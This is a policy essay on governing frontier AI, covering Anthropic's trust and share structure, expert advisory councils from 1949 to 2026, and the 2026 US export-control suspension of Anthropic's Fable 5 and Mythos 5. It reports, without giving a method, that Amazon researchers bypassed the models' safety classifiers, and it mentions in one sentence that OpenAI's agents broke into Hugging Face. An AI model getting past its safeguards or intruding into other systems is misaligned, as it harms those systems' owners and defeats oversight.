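Anthropic's trustees still have to know what to ask for, which is hard when warnings can fail to reach even a company's own leaders, as happened at OpenAI. The trustees also have other work. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The trustees depend on managers and directors to tell them when something is wrong.

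Until recently, it was fair to complain that the Trust's terms were secret. The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October 2026 that they were still undisclosed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its share-offering documents four days later. Loops had also asked for a separate Voting Agreement that might restrict which directors the Trust can choose. Rijo's description of the filing mentions a stockholders' agreement but no Voting Agreement, so the Voting Agreement may have ended or been renamed.

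Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish annually, ends with a commentary from the Trust. The trustees could use each commentary to disclose how often the board consulted them and how often it rejected their advice, which would make their influence much easier to judge.

### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

The prospectus describes five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them.

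| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

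The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, so the founders can choose all three. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning to public shareholders that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that the founders' extra votes are meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure.

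That protects the Trust from a hostile investor, but it also strengthens the managers whom the Trust's directors supervise. The founders' share expires once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. The Trust's share does not expire, so the trustees should become more powerful as the founders leave.

Zinner reports that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board has an additional approval requirement. If that approval must come from someone outside the Trust, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors, which is less than a majority.

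Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, so she learns in advance who may help choose the directors who supervise her.

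Public benefit law does not settle how the board should balance safety against profit. Experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

If the board held back a profitable model, the decision could quickly become costly. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it must pay about $70.7 billion of that by the end of September 2027, according to Zinner. The share sale raised about $117 billion, which should cover the first year. But Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. If the board held the model back for long enough, Anthropic might miss those targets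 and lose money it had planned to spend on computers.

Zinner cautions that no supplier is known to have used such contracts to pressure Anthropic. However, OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that a partner without a board seat could greatly influence the outcome. Anthropic's trustees can choose directors who are willing to lose revenue for safety, but those directors would still have to pay for computing power.

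## Expert councils that can only advise

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who ignore their advice. Most expert councils have no such power, so their influence depends on whether decision-makers want to listen or would find it awkward not to. Few AI councils have left a record detailed enough to show how a decision-maker sets advice aside, but the US government left such a record in 1949 and 1950, when it decided to develop the hydrogen bomb against the advice of its own scientists.

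### The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Commission, a group of five civilians, ran the American nuclear weapons programme. By law it had a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, whom the president appointed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super.

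All eight members of the General Advisory Committee who met on 29 and 30 October 1949 advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. They gave it a better than even chance of working within five years, but objected that its power had no built-in limit and that using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build it. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response.

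The majority also argued that existing atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively as a Super. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought the majority was contradicting itself. In a letter to President Truman, he asked why the Super should be singled out if it could do no more than existing weapons, and argued that it had to be militarily decisive if it was vastly more destructive. He calculated that the United States would need about 143 ordinary atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might.

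I think the scientists' position was more consistent than McMahon admitted. By his own figures, Moscow covered only about 120 square miles, so a much larger bomb could kill many more people around the city without adding much military value. But he also listed other possible targets, including fleets and scattered airfields, and nobody had done a military study that could settle the question.

### How Truman's government set the advice aside

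The Commission normally decided for itself whether to develop a new weapon. Lilienthal (1949) explained in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that the commissioners passed this question to Truman because they thought the consequences were too great for them to decide alone. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chair, and two colleagues opposed development. The other two commissioners wanted to try secret talks with the Soviet Union and build the bomb if those failed.

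Truman then asked three officials to advise him: Lilienthal; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured the bomb; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who was undecided. No member of the scientists' committee was among them, although its secretary, John Manley, joined the staff group that prepared their report. Manley complained that the military had full access to the Commission's technical information but told the Commission almost nothing about how it would use the weapon, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission.

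The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, had already made up their minds. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), written in November, they called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. By 13 January 1950 they had finished a critique of the scientists' arguments. Lilienthal wanted to send the critique to Oppenheimer, but a White House official told him on 23 January that Truman considered it "confidential advice to the President". Lilienthal could show it only to his fellow commissioners.

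McMahon had read the scientists' secret report aloud to his colleagues in Congress two weeks earlier. Supporters of the bomb could therefore criticize the scientists' case in detail, but the scientists could not read or answer the military's reply.

By 27 January the commissioners who had opposed the bomb would no longer defend that position before Congress. On 31 January the three officials recommended going ahead. Acheson's draft put off any decision on producing the weapon until scientists knew whether it could work, but Johnson had that clause removed. The three then met Truman for seven minutes, by Lilienthal's timing. Truman had already decided and asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?", according to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*.

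Truman publicly announced that day that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he approved preparations to produce materials for the bomb in quantity.

Hewlett and Duncan think the opponents damaged their own case by objecting on moral grounds, because they gave up the protection technical advisers usually enjoy and exposed themselves to political attack. McMahon did accuse the scientists of going far beyond their competence. But purely technical objections did not fare much better. Commission staff member Paul Fine calculated that unless the Supers were very large, they would barely damage more area than the ordinary bombs the same materials could produce. The Defense Department's next draft mostly repeated its earlier conclusions.

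The scientists lost, but their advice gained three months for debate. Lilienthal told Acheson that if the Commission had supported the Super in November, nobody would have considered the wider issues. Coffey doubts that winning would have mattered much, because the Soviet Union was already working on its own hydrogen bomb and its success would have pushed the United States to follow.

### Google's nine-day council

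Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) presented it as adding to the internal processes that put the company's AI principles into practice. Google asked eight outsiders to advise on questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Adams reported in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* that they were supposed to meet four times that year.

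Within a week one member, the academic Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. He said on Twitter that he did not believe the council was the "right forum" for such questions, according to Mobile World Live. The Star's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reported that a group of employees also campaigned against the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 4 April Google ended the council because it could not "function as we wanted".

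The council had no chance to influence any product. Google's employees had no formal say in its membership, but they helped end it within a few days. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, but the company could choose whom to ask and whether to share the answers.

### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, after lawsuits and news reports raised concerns about ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. The members' job was to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI at all ages, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The company kept the right to decide. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* states that the company "remains accountable" for its choices.

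At about the same time, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would begin to allow erotica (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*). He had not told his staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The council therefore began work after Altman had already announced one of the most sensitive decisions in its field.

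In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for this "adult mode", and the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. One member pointed to users who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to the chatbot and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

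OpenAI's age-detection system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly underage users.

OpenAI went on developing adult mode after the council objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It later postponed the launch indefinitely but maintained that the feature was still coming, The Decoder reported. The council's unanimous objection did not make OpenAI drop the plan. It may have contributed to the delay, but the failures in age detection gave OpenAI a good reason to wait even without the objection.

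In April 2026, a document from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme for children's online safety, still described the council as guiding OpenAI's work. That may be accurate for less contentious matters. For example, OpenAI had informally consulted many of the same experts while developing parental controls. A company can follow advice on how to design a safeguard without giving anything up, so it can take such advice much more easily than advice not to launch a product.

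### The Homeland Security board

The US Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and public officials.

The board's main product was a voluntary framework, which the department published in November 2024. It set out what AI developers, cloud computing companies and infrastructure operators should each do to keep these systems safe. The chief executives on the board could have ordered their own companies to comply, so the board could influence frontier developers without a new law. But they had little reason to recommend anything that would cost those companies much.

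The board did not last long enough to show which of these mattered more. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. A spokesperson told The Record that the department "will no longer tolerate any advisory committee" that pushes agendas undermining its national security mission (*Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). Because the order covered every committee, it is poor evidence of what the new administration thought of the AI board's work.

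In a letter, a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because no replacements were ready (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025). The department instead abolished the AI board in March (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, 2025).

The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) shows why the board was so easy to terminate. It was "discretionary", meaning no law required the department to have one. Truman would have needed Congress to abolish his scientists' committee, although he could ignore its advice.

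### The United Nations' scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the panel as the "direct product" of a recommendation by an earlier UN advisory group. In this case governments acted on expert advice about AI, but the body they created is also advisory.

The UN Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They come from every region and from universities, companies, governments and civil society, but they do not represent their employers or countries. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety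 panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

The panel's role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026). It publishes an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it cannot set rules or order a company to hand over a model for testing.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared at the start of July. It covers seven areas, from the progress of AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel found that companies do many of the safety assessments of their own technology, and that AI needs stronger independent evaluation and common standards. It also warned that by the time the evidence is clear enough to guide governments, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs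 the panel, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The panel published its report a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so delegates could use it in their discussions. Governments don't have to reply to the report, so they can easily set aside the problems it describes, although the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called those problems "impossible to set aside" in a UN statement.

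American opposition is a serious weakness because so many frontier developers are based in the United States. Congress and federal agencies have far more power over those companies than the UN does. They can still use the panel's findings, but a government that voted against the panel is unlikely to feel much obligation to do so.

The panel also has to persuade readers that it is independent. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that in September 2026 the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation into the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not prove that anyone softened a finding. But they matter because a scientific panel, unlike a regulator, cannot enforce the law and has very little influence if people distrust it.

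### What gives advice weight without a vote

Advisers have the best chance of changing a plan before anyone powerful has committed to it. In March 1950, two months after Truman overruled Oppenheimer's committee, the Atomic Energy Commission had to choose a reactor design to produce bomb materials. Its staff had compared four designs and leaned towards one from North American Aviation. Walter Zinn, a physicist at the Argonne laboratory, then proposed another.

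The committee favoured reactors that used natural uranium and heavy water, and advised the Commission to ask the chemical company du Pont to design, build and run them. In May two senior officials went to du Pont's headquarters to negotiate this. The committee was not the only influence, since Zinn had argued for a similar design and the staff had kept du Pont informed. But although its scientists could not stop the bomb, their advice helped the government move from comparing options to a definite plan for producing the bomb's materials.

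Early consultation is less useful if officials withhold their real reasons. That same spring, the Commission wanted to cancel a reactor meant to generate electricity while producing its own fuel. An official emphasised the design's flaws and high cost to the committee, which endorsed the cancellation without knowing the main argument for it. Oppenheimer was annoyed to learn afterwards how much weight the Commission had given to military priorities.

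Publication makes advice harder to ignore because outsiders can compare it with what the decision-maker does. Oppenheimer's committee asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement, but its report stayed secret until the 1970s. Newspapers had to rely on leaks, and the scientists could not correct them. The public likewise learned of the OpenAI council's objections from a newspaper. If the council could publish its advice, OpenAI would have to weigh the embarrassment of overruling it before deciding.

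A duty to reply, such as Meta's 60-day deadline for answering its Oversight Board, goes further than publication alone because the decision-maker has to give reasons that the advisers can check. In 1950 the military wrote the scientists a detailed reply, but they never saw it. OpenAI could have answered its council by stating the highest age-detection error rate it would accept before launching adult mode. That would have turned a general disagreement about protecting minors into a test the company could pass or fail. The reply has to arrive before the decision is final, so that the advisers can still influence it.

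Advisers can also resign publicly. Some members of Oppenheimer's committee considered resigning on the day of Truman's decision, but Lilienthal urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest. Secrecy would in any case have kept them from fully explaining their reasons. Acquisti faced no such restriction when he left Google's council, and his departure added to the pressure that ended it.

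A member can resign only once, and the council then loses a critic. Threatening to resign is therefore often more useful than resigning, provided the decision-maker values the council's reputation. OpenAI presents its council to parents and regulators as a source of guidance, so it would have something to lose if all eight members resigned over adult mode. The Homeland Security board had no such leverage because the administration was happy to see its members go.

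## United States federal review of new models in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the federal government's main body for examining frontier models, but it had about as much formal power as an expert council. By the end of June, other officials were deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From voluntary testing to Executive Order 14409

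CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The administration announced further agreements in May 2026, but these were also voluntary.

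CAISI therefore depended on the developers' goodwill. However, Aghion and Tirole's economic model suggests that developers may share more with a tester that has no veto than with a licensing authority.

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the government's attitude. When the company announced the model in April, it warned that the consequences of a public release "could be severe" (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and hacking on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly postponed it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

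Executive Order 14409 gave most of the work to security agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the system. They only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent. The agencies write the classified hacking tests, and the NSA's director determines what makes a model a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then decide whether to offer the government the preview of up to 30 days and work with it to choose early partners.

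Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still follow the order. The order also has no rule for what happens if the tests reveal a serious danger. The Congressional Research Service adds that the system could miss models if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short.

Near the end of the order, one clause provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing requirement, but it applies only to the section on frontier models. Another preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and a third prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. Officials could therefore restrict a model under an older law without breaking the order's promise, and they did so ten days later.

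### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Amazon's chief executive warns the White House; the Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
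| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer and is meant for trusted partners who defend computer systems. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government, which approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If that is right, the government changed its mind within three days of the launch.

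Amazon prompted the change. Its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, and on 12 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that this created a cybersecurity risk. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS NewsHour that the president agreed and his team quickly imposed the restrictions. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. That makes its warning more credible, though Jassy may not have expected the government to respond so strongly.

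According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, so it applied to internal use. OpenAI's safety committee has no confirmed power over internal use.

### What the government and Anthropic said about the flaw

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter to the company. Dawn reported that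 he wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence. At the end of June, it added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

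The bypass could be real and still do little harm. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. As a precaution, they also block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets past a classifier may reach only harmless material. Anthropic said Amazon's technique was a bypass of this kind.

Outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic on this point. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI would describe the result the same way, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had found unacceptable.

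Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. Officials could reply that they had to act before anyone knew what the technique could do, since a method that exposes small flaws now might soon expose serious ones, but the same worry applied to the other companies' models.

Politics may explain some of the difference. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict a model, which suggests that punishing Anthropic was not its only motive.

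### The terms of return

Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first because the government could choose who used it. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

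Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

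Anthropic also changed the product by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research.

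This was one of the most effective interventions in frontier AI so far at changing a developer's plans, but it is much less clear that it made anyone safer. If the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, the new classifier mainly blocks that work. The shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them to protect computer systems, which was the main complaint in the experts' open letter.

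### The law behind the order

Lutnick signed the letter, so the formal decision was his. He used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In the letter, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, Dawn reported.

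The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the government has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government can issue them quickly because it does not have to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments.

No other department had to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

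The legal dispute is about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under US rules, a company can export a technology by sending it abroad or by "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the country. Fable's weights stay on the company's servers, and users receive only its answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that the department said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

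The department could argue that foreign rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers, so access gives them some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. The possibility of copying a model from its answers seems no stronger a reason to apply those rules.

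Rozenshtein suggested a better argument for the government, that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build a hacking tool. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. The letter also barred nearly all foreigners, although it cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a few named countries.

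Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, but he wrote the day before the letter became public and had to guess at its contents. The Harvard essay was written with access to the text, so its doubts deserve more weight. Those doubts are also supported by a bill the House of Representatives passed in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the existing rules already covered it.

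### OpenAI narrows the release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

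The government made a request of OpenAI but does not appear to have issued a formal order. OpenAI agreed exactly two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two best models. Sobhan reported that Altman wrote that the company did not think the process was quite "optimal", and Axios reported that OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable.

OpenAI might have agreed anyway. It had been discussing its plans with the government for some time, and 12 days is a modest delay for a company that wants good relations with Washington. But it had just seen a competitor's recall, which gave it an obvious reason not to risk refusing.

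### A review framework that few people have read

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The government had classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework itself, which it still did not publish. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

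The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to discuss the framework. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese business report on the meeting, 高 (2026) wrote that only the companies present would learn the details. Those attending were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been quite as final as the official had suggested. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury secretary and Lutnick shared the lead.

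One important detail of the framework did become public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is strange from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release is most valuable for open models. The exemption makes more sense if officials think open models are not yet dangerous enough to review, or want to avoid burdening the companies that publish them.

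Several groups pressed the government to publish the framework. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask how it judged models. In September a coalition from the left and right called for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records and received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of a few people involved.

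The White House had not published the framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. It is unconfirmed whether the White House has released it since.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what the government fears most. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on deadlines, appeals and who makes the decision. A company that was not at the August meeting cannot prepare for a review without knowing how it works.

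The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, from September 2026, called for independent board committees. It was only "morally binding", so nobody can sue or fine a developer for ignoring it, whereas some of the new state laws are enforceable. OpenAI already had such a committee when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a promise to create one is worth little unless it specifies what the committee can stop, what information it receives and who works for it.

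### Is this de facto licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the American system is voluntary "in name only". He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but says the government now sets the standards that models must meet, influences who receives them early and decides when companies may release them. In his view, the export order served as a threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's narrowed release showed that the threat worked.

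Some officials have used language that supports him. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported. Kessler, the official in charge of penalties, was more direct in July. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's process, S&P Global reported. His mention of penalties in that answer makes it hard to call the programme voluntary.

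The administration argues that it acted on a particular danger and has not created a general requirement. Kessler denied that the June letter was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He told a Republican congressman who asked about the bureau's policies that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The June order disclaims any licensing power over new models, and developers of open models face no review.

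Conner makes a stronger case about the threat than for his claim that approval has become routine, which relies mainly on two models in one month. Better evidence would be a developer releasing a covered model without offering the government a preview. If the developer faced no consequences, the programme would be more voluntary than he thinks. But the thresholds are secret, so outsiders might not recognise such a case.

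The American system also differs from ordinary licensing in that a developer may release a model without waiting for approval, unless officials object. They can object at any time, even after launch. A cautious company may behave much the same under either system, because a recall disrupts its customers far more than a delay does. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how a large developer of closed models probably has to plan, but it overstates how regularly the government is known to decide on releases.

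### The case for acting fast

Some lawyers think an urgent threat requires broad discretion. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a blog post by the law firm Centre Law Group, called the government's case persuasive on one reading of the events. On that reading, if officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, they were right to stop access at once and judge the technical merits later. A public hearing would have taken weeks and might have taught attackers the technique.

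This is a good argument for the decision on the evening of 12 June, because a government that waits for certainty may act after someone has already used the flaw, and it can lift a mistaken suspension. The argument is weaker for the two and a half weeks that followed. By 15 June Anthropic's engineers were in the same building as officials, and there was time for another body to check whether the danger was real. Judging the merits later also requires someone to do it, and Anthropic had to negotiate with the same department that had issued the order.

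Some of the order's critics want the government to have emergency powers. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Rozenshtein recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

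### The power is real, but who can review it?

The federal government has real power over American developers. It used a single letter to remove a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, then obtained a technical change and new commitments. A request alone led OpenAI to limit its next release. None of the company boards and expert councils has a comparable record.

CAISI's role in this is harder to judge. Kessler told Congress that assessing models was CAISI's job and not his bureau's, but he did not describe any CAISI report that recommended the June order. If CAISI's tests can now lead to a shutdown, developers also have a new reason to be careful about what they show it. The government may therefore have more power over releases but learn less about models beforehand.

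It is much less certain that anyone can review how the government uses this power. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules that let people challenge federal agencies in court. People may still be able to claim that the department exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. A company called Legion Legaltech made such claims in a lawsuit on 23 June, which the Harvard Law Review essay cites. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

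Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects courts to settle these questions eventually. Quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he called for cases that would show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are protected expression under the First Amendment. He also asked who outside the developers would have legal standing to sue. This matters in practice because a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, rather than sue. A developer's customers depend less on that goodwill, but they may find it harder to prove that the order harmed them in a way a court can remedy.

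Ball admits that national security will make such cases difficult. A First Amendment victory could also protect a dangerous model. A law could allow emergency orders while limiting how long they last, which a court ruling on free speech probably could not do.

Members of Congress from both parties asked questions at a hearing in July and got some useful answers, including Kessler's admission that no other department had reviewed the letter. But the controls had already ended, so the hearing could not have changed them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that rarely agrees with Conner's about regulation, also wants Congress to pass a proper framework. It called the shortage of known facts a troubling sign for the rule of law.

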